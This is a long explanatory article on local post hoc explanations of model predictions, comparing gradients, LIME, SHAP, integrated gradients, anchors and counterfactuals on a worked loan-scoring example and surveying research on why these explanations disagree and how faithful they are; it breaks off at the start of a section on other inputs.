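# What Local Post Hoc Explanations of Model Predictions Leave Unexplained

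## What does a local explanation of one prediction report?

A local post hoc explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave one particular output for one particular input. A separate method computes it after training. The model itself is a mathematical function that a training procedure has fitted to past cases. It takes in a list of facts about a new case, called features, and returns a number or a label. For a loan application the features might be income, debts and payment history, and the number might be a risk score. Automated systems now help to settle who gets a loan, a university place or a job interview. Many people have argued that those affected have a right to an explanation, and local post hoc methods are currently the most prominent way of getting one, according to Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*

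People want local explanations because most useful models are too large to read. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three features, and even that network had 941 weights.

A local explanation concerns a single prediction, while a global one concerns the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. The alternative to post hoc explanation is interpretability by design, where the developer restricts training to models that people can follow, such as short decision trees. The distinction between the two is not sharp. Molnar (2025), in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, points out that multiplying each feature in a linear regression by its coefficient, then subtracting the average of that product over the data,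 gives Shapley values, which are usually considered a post hoc method.

Many post hoc methods do not examine the model's internals. Molnar describes their common routine as altering some data, collecting the model's outputs for the altered data, and aggregating those outputs. The result describes the model's function and may not match anything in the world. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) note in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that anyone can change an input to a computer system and observe the effect, which makes causes inside the system easier to establish than causes in nature. Such an experiment does not necessarily reveal anything about causes outside the system.

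### Where the methods came from

Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) recall in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a substantial explanation component. Programs of that generation ran on rules that people had written, so an explanation could display the rule. A neural network has no such rule. The methods used today to explain its predictions mostly date from 2016 to 2018, and their inventors designed them for rather different purposes.

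Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) to help people judge whether to trust a prediction enough to act on it, and whether to trust a model enough to deploy it. In one example, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting" and "Host", a problem its accuracy didn't reveal. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

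*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presented SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a framework that covered six existing methods, including LIME. When an explanation looked odd, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan could not tell whether the model or the explanation method was at fault. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), they therefore listed properties that any such method should have and built integrated gradients to satisfy them.

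Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations to help a person affected by a decision understand it, contest it, or find out what to change to get a better result next time. The person does not need to understand the model's internal logic. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) addressed a weakness in LIME, their earlier method. A LIME explanation of the prediction for "This movie is not bad" may give the word "not" a positive weight, but a reader cannot tell in which other sentences that holds. *Anchors* instead explains a prediction with a rule, called an anchor, that includes the range of cases to which it applies.

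### Slopes and local fits

A small example can carry all of these methods. Suppose a lender's model computes the risk score

f = 3a + b²

where a is the number of payments an applicant has missed and b is a debt level. The lender refuses every application that scores 10 or more. One applicant has missed one payment and has a debt level of 3, so her score is 3 + 9 = 12 and the lender refuses her. Nobody needs a post hoc method for so short a formula, but it allows a check of every explanation by hand.

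The simplest explanation is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes when one feature changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. The rate for missed payments is 3 at every point. The rate for debt is 2b, which is 6 at the applicant's level, so the gradient is (3, 6). Because these slopes are measured at a single point, they can be misleading for a change of any size. Multiplying the debt slope of 6 by the applicant's three units of debt predicts that eliminating the debt would lower the score by 18, but it would actually lower it by 9.

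A gradient can also be zero for a feature that affected the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function of one input whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. When the input is 2, the gradient is zero, even though increasing the input from 0 raised the output from 0 to 1.

LIME fits a simple model over a neighbourhood, where the gradient measures a slope at a point. It first describes the case in components that a person can recognise, each of them either present or absent: words in a text, or patches of an image. It then makes altered copies of the case by deleting random selections of components, and runs the model on every copy. Copies close to the original receive a large weight and distant ones a small weight, according to the formula exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.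 Finally LIME fits a linear model g to the outputs by minimising

Σ weight(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

over the altered copies z, while capping the number of components that g may use. The coefficients of g are the explanation. Everything depends on the choice of components. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of present and absent patches could explain.

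If an absent feature is set to zero, the loan applicant's four possible copies score 12 (both features kept), 9 (only debt), 3 (only the missed payment) and 0 (neither). A linear model with coefficients of 3 for the missed payment and 9 for debt fits all four exactly, so LIME gives those coefficients however the copies are weighted. A fit to the raw feature values, with copies spread evenly on either side of the applicant, would instead give 3 and 6, the same as the gradient. Accordingly, Günther and colleagues list LIME among the variants of gradients, while Lundberg and Lee group it with methods that divide an output into shares.

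### Dividing the score into shares

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) distinguish methods that approximate the model near the case from methods that compare the case with a baseline. A baseline is a reference input, or a set of them, that may be far from the case. SHAP and integrated gradients both need one. Like the gradient and LIME, they are feature attributions, which assign a number to every feature.

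SHAP borrows its arithmetic from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the joint earnings of a group of players according to what each contributes. In SHAP the players are features and the earnings are the model's output. The calculation starts from the baseline and switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how far the output moves at each switch. The size of a move can depend on which switches came earlier, so the calculation runs through every possible order and averages. Written as a formula, the Shapley value of feature j among d features is

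φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j. Here v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest come from the baseline, so the second bracket is the effect of adding j to S. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before j (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*).

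A baseline of no missed payments and no debt scores 0. Adding the missed payment first raises the score to 3, and then adding the debt raises it to 12. In the other order, the score rises to 9 and then to 12. The missed payment contributes 3 and the debt 9 in both orders, so the Shapley values are (3, 9). If the baseline is instead an applicant with the same debt and no missed payments, it scores 9. The missed payment still adds 3, but the debt is the same in both cases and adds nothing, so the values are (3, 0).

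In both results, the values sum to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline, as the rule that defines this family requires. The first pair sums to 12 − 0 and the second to 12 − 9. Lundberg and Lee call this rule local accuracy, and other authors call it completeness.

In practice the baseline is often a population. Suppose past applicants are spread evenly over the twenty combinations of zero to three missed payments and whole debt levels from 0 to 4. Their average score is 10.5, with 4.5 from missed payments and 6 from debt. The applicant's Shapley values are then 3 − 4.5 = −1.5 for her missed payment and 9 − 6 = 3 for her debt, which sum to 1.5, the gap between her score and the average. The value for her missed payment is now negative because the average applicant in this population has missed more payments than she has. A person could easily misread the minus sign to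 mean that a missed payment lowers the score, when in this model it raises the score. Explanations often conflict because they use different baselines.

The appeal of Shapley values rests largely on a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that add up in this way, only one satisfies three conditions. It must match the model's output for the case, give nothing to a missing feature, and not lower a feature's value if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The theorem takes v as given, but the output of a model that lacks some of its features can be defined in more than one way. Lundberg and Lee average over the missing features in a way that accounts for their statistical dependence on the known ones. A widely used alternative, which Günther and colleagues adopt, ignores that dependence.

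Exact calculation also requires evaluating 2^d sets for d features, which Sarpong and Commey judge generally infeasible beyond about twenty features. Software therefore samples the sets or uses the structure of particular kinds of model, such as decision trees.

Integrated gradients reach a similar division by another route. The method draws a straight line from the baseline x′ to the case x, measures the gradient all the way along it, and accumulates the results:

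IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case. The plain gradient misses a feature's effect when the case lies on a flat stretch, but averaging over the line includes the slope that led there. For the applicant and the baseline (0, 0), the slope for missed payments is 3 throughout, so its share is 1 × 3 = 3. The slope for debt grows steadily from 0 to 6, with an average of 3, so its share is 3 × 3 = 9. The result is again (3, 9), and the shares sum to the difference in score.

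Integrated gradients agree with SHAP here because missed payments and debt do not interact in the formula. Sundararajan and colleagues show how the two methods differ when features do interact. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the case is (1, 3). Along the straight line from baseline to case, the first input is always the smaller one, so integrated gradients assign it the entire output of 1. SHAP gives each input one half, because the output rises only when the second input switches, and each input comes second in one of the two orderings. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either answer is "somewhat subjective". Their argument about computation is firmer. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and far too many orderings to evaluate, whereas integrated gradients need only 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

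### Rules and nearest alternatives

Anchors and counterfactuals don't assign shares to features. Both explain the label, which in the loan example is "refuse" for scores of 10 or more and "grant" for lower scores.

An anchor is an if-then rule that the case satisfies and under which the model nearly always returns the same label. Two probabilities describe it:

precision = the probability that a case that satisfies the rule has the same label as the applicant

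coverage = the probability that a case satisfies the rule at all

The user sets a minimum precision, and Ribeiro and colleagues use 95%. The goal is to find the rule with the widest coverage among those that reach this minimum. Checking every possible rule would take too long, so the basic search starts with an empty rule, which applies to every case, and adds one condition at a time. It tests each candidate on sampled cases and stops when the precision is high enough. For a model that predicted bad loans on the website Lending Club, one anchor was a credit score of 649 or less. In a middle range of credit scores, the anchor also included the size of the loan.

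For the applicant, "a at least 1 and b at least 3" is an anchor with a precision of 1, because everyone who fits it scores at least 3 + 9 = 12 and is refused. Six of the twenty combinations in the population fit the rule, so its coverage is 30%. Dropping the first condition raises the coverage to 40%, but a person with a debt level of 3 and no missed payments scores 9 and gets the loan, so the precision falls to seven in eight, below the 95% mark. The anchor gives no information about people outside the rule, who may or may not be refused.

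A counterfactual explanation is the nearest input that receives a different label. Wachter and colleagues illustrate the idea with an applicant who earns £30,000 and would have received the loan on £45,000. To find such a point x′ for a case x, they minimise

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the output the person would like, d measures distance, and λ sets the priority of reaching y′ over staying close. The search raises λ step by step until it finds a close enough solution. In ordinary use it is a heuristic and may stop at a point that has the other label without being the nearest one.

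Without the missed payment, the applicant's score would be 9 and she would get the loan. This is one counterfactual explanation. Another is that with a debt level of 2 and the missed payment still on record, her score would be 7. If debt comes in whole levels, each alternative is one step away, but whether the two steps are equally long depends on the definition of distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's typical spread in the data, so that a change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. In the population of twenty, the two features have equal spreads, so the two counterfactuals remain tied. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several diverse counterfactuals whether or not there is a tie, because the nearest one may involve something a person cannot change.

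The nearest point by mathematical distance may also be impossible in practice. If a and b could take any value, the nearest point at the edge of approval would be about 0.85 missed payments and a debt level of 2.73. In the data for the law student network, race was coded as 0 or 1, but the first counterfactuals gave it fractional and negative values. After the researchers forced race to be 0 or 1, one counterfactual included a grade-point average of 8.4. Rescaling the features brought the averages back into a normal range.

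### Different questions about the same score

All the calculations for the applicant are correct, and they concern one formula and one person.

| Method | Result for the applicant | Question behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 6) | How fast would the score change if one feature moved slightly? |
| LIME, features present or absent | (3, 9) | Which simple weighted sum best imitates the model on altered copies of this case? |
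| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | (3, 9) | How does the gap between her and someone with no debt and no missed payments divide between the features? |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 3) | (3, 0) | How does the gap between her and someone with the same debt and no missed payments divide? |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (3, 9) | How much of the gap builds up through each feature on a straight line from baseline to case? |
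| Anchor | a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 3, precision 1 | Which facts about her are enough for the same label? |
| Counterfactual | a = 0 gives a score of 9 | What is the smallest change that leads to another label? |

Someone asking whether the debt or the missed payment was "the reason" could use the first Shapley result to blame mainly the debt, or the second to blame the missed payment alone. The counterfactual in the table also points to the missed payment, though reducing the debt would have worked too. "Reason" is too vague a term to determine which answer is right.

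Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that an explanation is a statistic of a complicated function, much as an average is a statistic of a dataset. This seems the most sensible way to think about local explanations. The mean and median of the same incomes can differ widely without either being wrong, and people who use them have to know what each one measures. Bordt and colleagues complain that papers on explanation methods scarcely discuss how their statistics relate to the questions people have.

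### Output, decision and consequence

The applicant's own question is likely to be "why was I turned down?", and that can mean at least three things.

She may be asking about the model's output, the score of 12, which is where these methods apply. They explain how the function arrived at 12 but leave open whether the function is right about her. Martens and colleagues distinguish why a system denied someone credit from why that person is not creditworthy. The second question is about the world, and a model can predict well from features that do not cause anyone to default.

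She may be asking about the decision, which is what the system does in her case. The system is everything that turns outputs into action. In this example, it consists of the model and a cut-off of 10 that somebody chose. With a cut-off of 13, the same score of 12 would have got her a loan, but the gradient and the Shapley values of the score would have been the same. Anchors and counterfactuals do take the cut-off into account because they work on the label, and in a system this simple the label and the decision coincide. Real systems may combine several models with business rules and blacklists. Fernández-Loría and colleagues observe that most counterfactual methods explain model predictions rather than system decisions, and that refusing credit is not the same as saying that a person will default.

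Or she may be asking what the refusal does to her, and what many such refusals do to people like her. She might lose a flat, or borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) deals with automated systems of this kind, in which institutions use predictions to make decisions that affect people's well-being and opportunities, and typically far fewer people make the decisions than live with the results. The formula 3a + b² has terms for missed payments and debt level but none for losing a flat, so a method that only feeds inputs to the formula and records the scores cannot show whether she will lose one.

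## Why do explanations of the same prediction disagree, and which is true to the model?

The loan formula is short enough to show why the applicant's explanations conflict, but real models rarely are. When two methods give different reasons for the same prediction, a data scientist has to work out whether the methods measure different things or whether one of them describes the model badly.

### How often methods disagree

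Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-two of them almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 of the 25 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign. Differences in the values did not bother them, because 24 of the 25 thought that values from different methods were not comparable. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against the same denial in another.

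The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. Four compare the k most important features in two explanations. Feature agreement is the share of features that both lists contain. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, sign agreement only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement only if both match. The other two compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features, one by rank correlation and the other by the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. The applicant's Shapley values were (3, 9) against an empty record and (−1.5, 3) against the population. Debt comes first in both, so rank agreement is perfect, but the other feature changes sign, so sign agreement is one half.

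Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: LIME, SHAP, the gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the case) and gradient × input (which multiplies each slope by the feature's value). The data covered news articles, photographs, 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each and 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features each. The models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks.

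For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple cases, meaning one method partly reversed the other's order. Sampling error is unlikely to be the cause, because Shapley values can be calculated exactly for only seven features, and the researchers gave the other sampling methods enough samples for their results to settle. Disagreement was greater for the loan applicants and greater still for the news articles, where most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on patches of an image, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 on individual pixels.

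In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for the same defendant and chose which to rely on. When they saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP 66.7% of the times it was an option and gradient × input 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third amounted to one explanation fitting their intuition better. Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Of these, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful, meaning that it described the model's computation more accurately.

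Choosing between explanations by intuition defeats one of their main purposes, which is to reveal unexpected model behavior. LIME was useful for the newsgroup classifier because it showed that the word "Posting" was important, which no one had expected.

### Baselines and neighbourhoods

Sarpong and Commey list several common baselines, including all zeros, the population average, a sample of training cases and, for images, a blurred copy. Even with the same model and the same applicant record, two populations can give a feature's value opposite signs. The applicant's value for her missed payment was −1.5 in a population whose missed payments were spread evenly from zero to three. It is 0 if they range from zero to two, and +1.5 if they range from zero to one.

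With a population baseline, the explanation of one person's score also depends on how the model scores everybody else. Suppose the lender changes the model so that a debt level of 4 adds 36 points instead of 16. This doesn't change the score of anyone with less debt, and the applicant's score is still 12. But the average contribution of debt across the population rises from 6 to 10, so her Shapley value for debt falls from 3 to −1.

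Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025), in *VARSHAP*, consider this dependence a defect in a supposedly local method. They instead draw replacement values from around the case itself and measure how much the output's variance falls when a feature is held fixed. This keeps the explanation local but loses the direction of the effect, so in a linear model, features with weights of 3 and −3 receive the same value.

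Methods that fit a simple model near the case require a similar choice of how wide "near" should be. Suppose a model has one input x and the output x³ − x, and the case is at x = 0. A straight line fitted very close to the case has a slope of about −1, so raising x appears to lower the output. The best-fitting line for copies spread evenly from −2 to 2 has a slope of +1.4. LIME's width setting σ can therefore determine the sign of an explanation.

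Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, put both kinds of choice into one framework. They showed that eight methods, including all six in the disagreement study, amount to fitting a linear model to the original one. The methods differ in which variations of the case they use and how they measure error. The gradient and SmoothGrad add small changes to the case, integrated gradients and gradient × input shrink the whole case towards zero, and LIME and SHAP switch features off. This explains why Krishna and colleagues found that, on the tabular data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients with gradient × input, but the two pairs did not agree well with each other.

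Han and colleagues also proved that no method is best everywhere. Let G be the set of simple models that an explanation may use, and define the distance from the full model f to G as

d(f, G) = the smallest worst-case error, over all inputs, that any model in G can achieve

However well an explanation fits f in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its worst error is at least d(f, G). The proof works by finding an input where the explanation does badly and constructing a neighbourhood that contains it. That input may be far from the case being explained, where nobody would want to use the explanation, which limits the theorem's practical importance. The theorem implies that no explanation is best in every neighbourhood, but there is a best one once someone specifies a neighbourhood and a measure of error.

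If f itself belongs to G, the distance is zero and a single explanation can be right everywhere. Han and colleagues use this case to guide the choice of method. For a linear model with weights 3 and 2, a good method should be able to return 3 and 2. That is a sensible minimum for someone who wants to know the model's weights, but dividing a score into shares is a different task.

### Features that go together

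LIME and the usual SHAP software alter features without accounting for how they are related. Suppose a lender's model takes both monthly and yearly income. Replacing only the yearly figure with another applicant's may produce someone who earns £2,000 a month and £90,000 a year. This combination is impossible and does not appear in the training data, so the model's score for it is an extrapolation. The explanation still uses that score along with the others.

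Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the example of a model whose third feature is always the product of the first two, so changing the third feature alone will almost certainly break that rule. They also point out that a model's owner can deliberately make the explanations misleading.

SHAP can avoid impossible inputs by taking the dependence between features into account, which gives conditional Shapley values. Ignoring it gives interventional ones. Suppose the lender also records a postcode band that happens to match each person's debt level exactly, and that the formula ignores the band. For the applicant and the original population of twenty, the two versions give:

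| Version | Missed payment | Debt | Postcode band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Conditional | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The conditional version gives the band a share because anyone who knows it also knows the debt. Whether that is a mistake depends on the purpose. Someone checking whether a lender's scores follow the boundaries of poor neighbourhoods may want to see that share, but it would mislead someone checking which inputs the formula uses. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, cites an earlier description of this choice as "true to the model or true to the data".

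If "faithful" means correctly describing what the model computes, the interventional version is more faithful, because it never credits a feature that has no effect on the output. But it includes the model's behaviour on people who cannot exist. The conditional version avoids such people but needs a second model of how all the features vary together, and that model's mistakes end up in the explanation. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. They also note that KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose algorithm, assumes that features are independent, so it in effect calculates the interventional version, although Lundberg and Lee defined the conditional one.

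### What a Shapley value leaves out

Kumar and colleagues object more broadly that Shapley values suit models that add up separate effects but explain little about models that don't. Suppose the output is the product of two independent features, each with an average of zero. If the features are 10 and 0.5, the output is 5, and each feature gets a Shapley value of 2.5. The two shares would be equal whatever the features' values, because knowing only one feature leaves the expected output at zero.

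The shares also depend on which columns are in the table. Adding an exact copy of the second feature raises the first feature's share under the conditional version from 2.5 to 3.33 and gives the second feature and its copy 0.83 each, even though the model's predictions for real cases have not changed. If the second feature were a sensitive one, such as sex, and the copy a harmless-looking substitute, two fairness audits of the same model could report different figures if only one included the copy.

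Kumar and colleagues raise another objection. Drawing on social science research, they argue that people who ask for an explanation want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Shapley values with a population baseline explain why a score differs from the average. But there may be no real case with the average score, and a refused applicant wants to know why she was refused rather than approved.

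People also distinguish causes that were necessary from causes that merely helped. In one example, a beetle grows long wings if it is kept at a certain temperature and carries at least one of two mutations. If a long-winged beetle has both mutations, the temperature was necessary but neither mutation was, because the other would have been enough at that temperature. Against a baseline with none of the three, the Shapley values are two-thirds for temperature and one-sixth for each mutation. This order is reasonable, but readers can't tell from the values that only the temperature was necessary.

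*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can be zero for a feature that is relevant to a prediction and non-zero for one that is irrelevant. The loan example contains something close to the first case. In the population with zero to two missed payments, the applicant's missed payment has a value of 0, although she would have got the loan without it. The value is correct because she has exactly the average number of missed payments, but it doesn't mean that the missed payment made no difference to the refusal.

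### Running the same method twice

Two explanations can differ even when the method, model and case are the same, because the software relies on random samples. Suppose it uses only two people from the population of twenty as the applicant's baseline. If it draws one person with no missed payments and another with one, both with a debt level of 2, her Shapley values are 1.5 for the missed payment and 5 for debt. It might instead draw one person with three missed payments and a debt level of 4, and another with two missed payments and a debt level of 1. Her values are then −4.5 for the missed payment and 0.5 for debt, so debt is no longer the main factor.

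Real software draws larger samples, but its explanations can still change from run to run. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times on each case, each time with a fresh sample of 100 baseline rows, a size that SHAP's own tutorials often use. For a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of borrowers, the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. Choosing the sample more carefully reduced this to 32.0%. With the same type of network on two much smaller datasets, the usual top feature ranked first in 96% to 97% of runs.

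The attributions themselves barely differed between runs, as measured by the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the order changed because several features had nearly equal attributions. On the borrower data, explanations of confident predictions sometimes varied more than those of uncertain ones.

Replacing the random sample with a few cluster averages made the results much more repeatable, but on the same data the top three features differed from those obtained with the full training set by more than the study's threshold in 78% to 90% of comparisons. The simplest way to address instability is to run SHAP several times and report the spread. This can be slow, since one set of explanations for 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor.

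Retraining the model adds further variation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which claims in its subtitle that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete, measures this effect separately from sampling noise. When neural networks were trained from different random starting points, 87% of feature pairs swapped order in more than a tenth of comparisons. When the network stayed fixed and only the sample of baseline rows changed, 11% did so with 50 rows and 4% with 200. But Hwang and colleagues found that retraining mattered more on small datasets and sampling mattered more on large ones.

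Retraining a network produces a different function, so an explanation that changes after retraining may still be faithful to each version. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, found that SHAP values differed between several accurate models of credit scores, even though one linear formula had generated all the scores. More sampling would not remove that difference.

Explanations also depend on how a dataset records its features. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) showed in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that routine steps such as grouping ages into bands can change SHAP's results. To compare these changes with ordinary sampling noise, Patel trained a model on census data to predict whether people earned over $50,000. Patel then left the model unchanged and replaced exact ages with the midpoints of 3, 5 or 10 bands. With three equally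 wide bands, for example, everyone under about 41 was treated as 29.

SHAP's value for age moved by more than its usual run-to-run variation under all six banding schemes. LIME's did so under only two, partly because LIME was already 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent. At most 5.8% of the predicted classes changed, and the order of the features barely changed. In the borrower data, the order changed while the values stayed steady, so measuring the stability of only one can miss instability in the other.

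Patel also proved that, for SHAP, banding the ages is exactly equivalent to rounding the age of the person being explained and the ages of the people in the baseline. The explanation therefore seems unstable partly because it is a stable explanation of a slightly different person.

### Does the explanation depend on the model at all?

Explanation methods could agree and still be unfaithful to the model, since they could share the same fault. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that an unfaithful explanation should fail. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two such tests for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a classifier.

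The first test replaces a neural network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects that learning should change. The second test trains a new network on shuffled labels. This network can memorise the shuffled labels but does no better than chance on new images, so a map that depends on the relation between images and labels should look different too.

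Maps from the plain gradient changed in both tests, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network to mark regions of the image. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that needs no training.

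Integrated gradients fell in between. After the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, the method's map still showed the outline of a bird, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the shape of the image remains visible regardless of what the network has learned. An observer could easily mistake that shape for evidence that the network had recognised a bird.

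The sanity checks became a common reference point and were later criticized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that their outcome depends on the task. If an image contains only one object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both show that object. The paper instead uses images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and produced visibly different maps for a random network, so it passed.

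That result weakens the case for rejecting guided backpropagation outright, but it does not make the method safe for finding faults in a network. If a map stays much the same after the weights are randomized, even in only some settings, it could hide a fault in those settings. Passing the test is also weak evidence, because a method that returned random noise would produce a different map every time and pass.

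### Can explanations expose a bad shortcut?

A more practical test is to give a model a known fault and check whether explanations reveal the fault. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the scenery. Feature attributions did highlight the background.

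The maps were much less useful for detecting wrong training labels. When 10% of the labels were wrong, the maps for mislabelled pictures looked much like those from a network that had learned the correct labels. The study also asked 54 people to judge whether various models were fit to sell. Participants had doubts about a model that relied on the background when they saw its attributions, but they did not firmly reject it. They rejected the model trained on wrong labels, mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong.

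Unlike an engineer checking an unfamiliar model, the experimenters knew what to look for, because they had planted the background themselves. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined the engineer's harder situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a model as faulty only if it assigned more than 85% of other images to that class when they added the cue.

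On images that contained the tag or the stripes, attributions pointed to the cue. They did worse with the blur, which has no distinct shape to highlight. On images without a cue, explanations of faulty and sound models were too similar to reveal the fault reliably. Some attributions also wrongly suggested that a sound model depended on a cue.

The researchers then tested 200 people, half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. None of the explanations helped people who had not been warned about possible cues. Only one approach helped those who had been warned, and only when the cues were visible. That approach measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names in advance, so it is not a feature attribution.

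LIME's success with the newsgroup classifier fits these results, because "Posting" was a visible and plainly irrelevant cue. Attributions seem better at confirming that a model uses a suspected cue than at revealing one nobody suspected. An engineer who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can explain its predictions for images that carry the tag, but may never look at such an image without that suspicion.

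*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) qualifies this negative result by proposing a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown cues and concluding that some may be effective. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) reports that a smoothed variant of integrated gradients scored better than the original on a different set of faithfulness tests, and that this ranking matched how well the methods located a planted cue. Differences between methods are therefore measurable, but a method that scores well with one kind of cue may still miss another.

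### Models with known answers

Planted cues test for one fault at a time. Explaining a model whose workings are fully known, such as the loan formula, is a more complete check. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) did this on a large scale in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*. They generated thousands of formulas that add up separate effects, some involving several features at once, and trained neural networks with the same additive structure, so that explanations could be compared with the true contribution of every effect.

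Interactions between features complicate the comparison. In the formula 3a + b·c, the product b·c is a single effect, but LIME and SHAP give b and c separate numbers. There is no agreed way to split a product, so Carmichael and Scheirer add the two numbers and compare the sum with the true value of b·c. They also score how closely the explanation's feature groups match the model's, because a method that put all the features in one group would otherwise score perfectly.

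SHAP did better than LIME and the three other methods tested. All five got worse as the number of features grew and as interactions became more numerous and complex. Explanations could also reproduce the model's output accurately while crediting the wrong features, so matching the output closely does not prove that an explanation is faithful to the model.

SHAP had an advantage in this comparison because the true answers were additive contributions, which SHAP is built to estimate. Other researchers have used gradients as the true answers for synthetic models. Carmichael and Scheirer object that a feature can have a negative slope and still make a positive contribution. The objection is fair, but a similar one applies to judging gradients by contributions. For the loan applicant, debt contributes 9 points and has a slope of 6, so whether a test marks SHAP or the gradient wrong depends on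 which of those numbers it takes as the truth.

Sarpong and Commey say that asking which explanation is correct is "usually ill-posed" until someone states the assumptions behind each. This is convincing when explanations differ in their baselines, their neighbourhoods or their use of conditional or interventional values, because each of these choices changes the quantity that a method calculates. Different assumptions don't account for two runs of SHAP that estimate the same quantity but give different top features, or for a saliency map that stays the same when the network's weights are randomised.

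Two explanations can disagree and both be correct. The data scientist who saw bankruptcy count for a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another concluded that the prediction deserved trust under only one of them, even though both could have been correct. The attribution for the applicant's missed payment changed from −1.5 to +1.5 only because the comparison group had cleaner records, and neither sign showed whether the model was right to refuse her.

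## What does an explanation reveal about how the model treats other inputs?

People usually read an explanation to act on it. If a lender tells the applicant that debt added 9 points to her score, she will probably expect the score to fall if she pays some of it off. Günther and colleagues describe a doctor who uses SHAP values to judge how a patient's outlook would change if someone acted on the highlighted feature. Both readers draw conclusions about other inputs from an explanation of one input.

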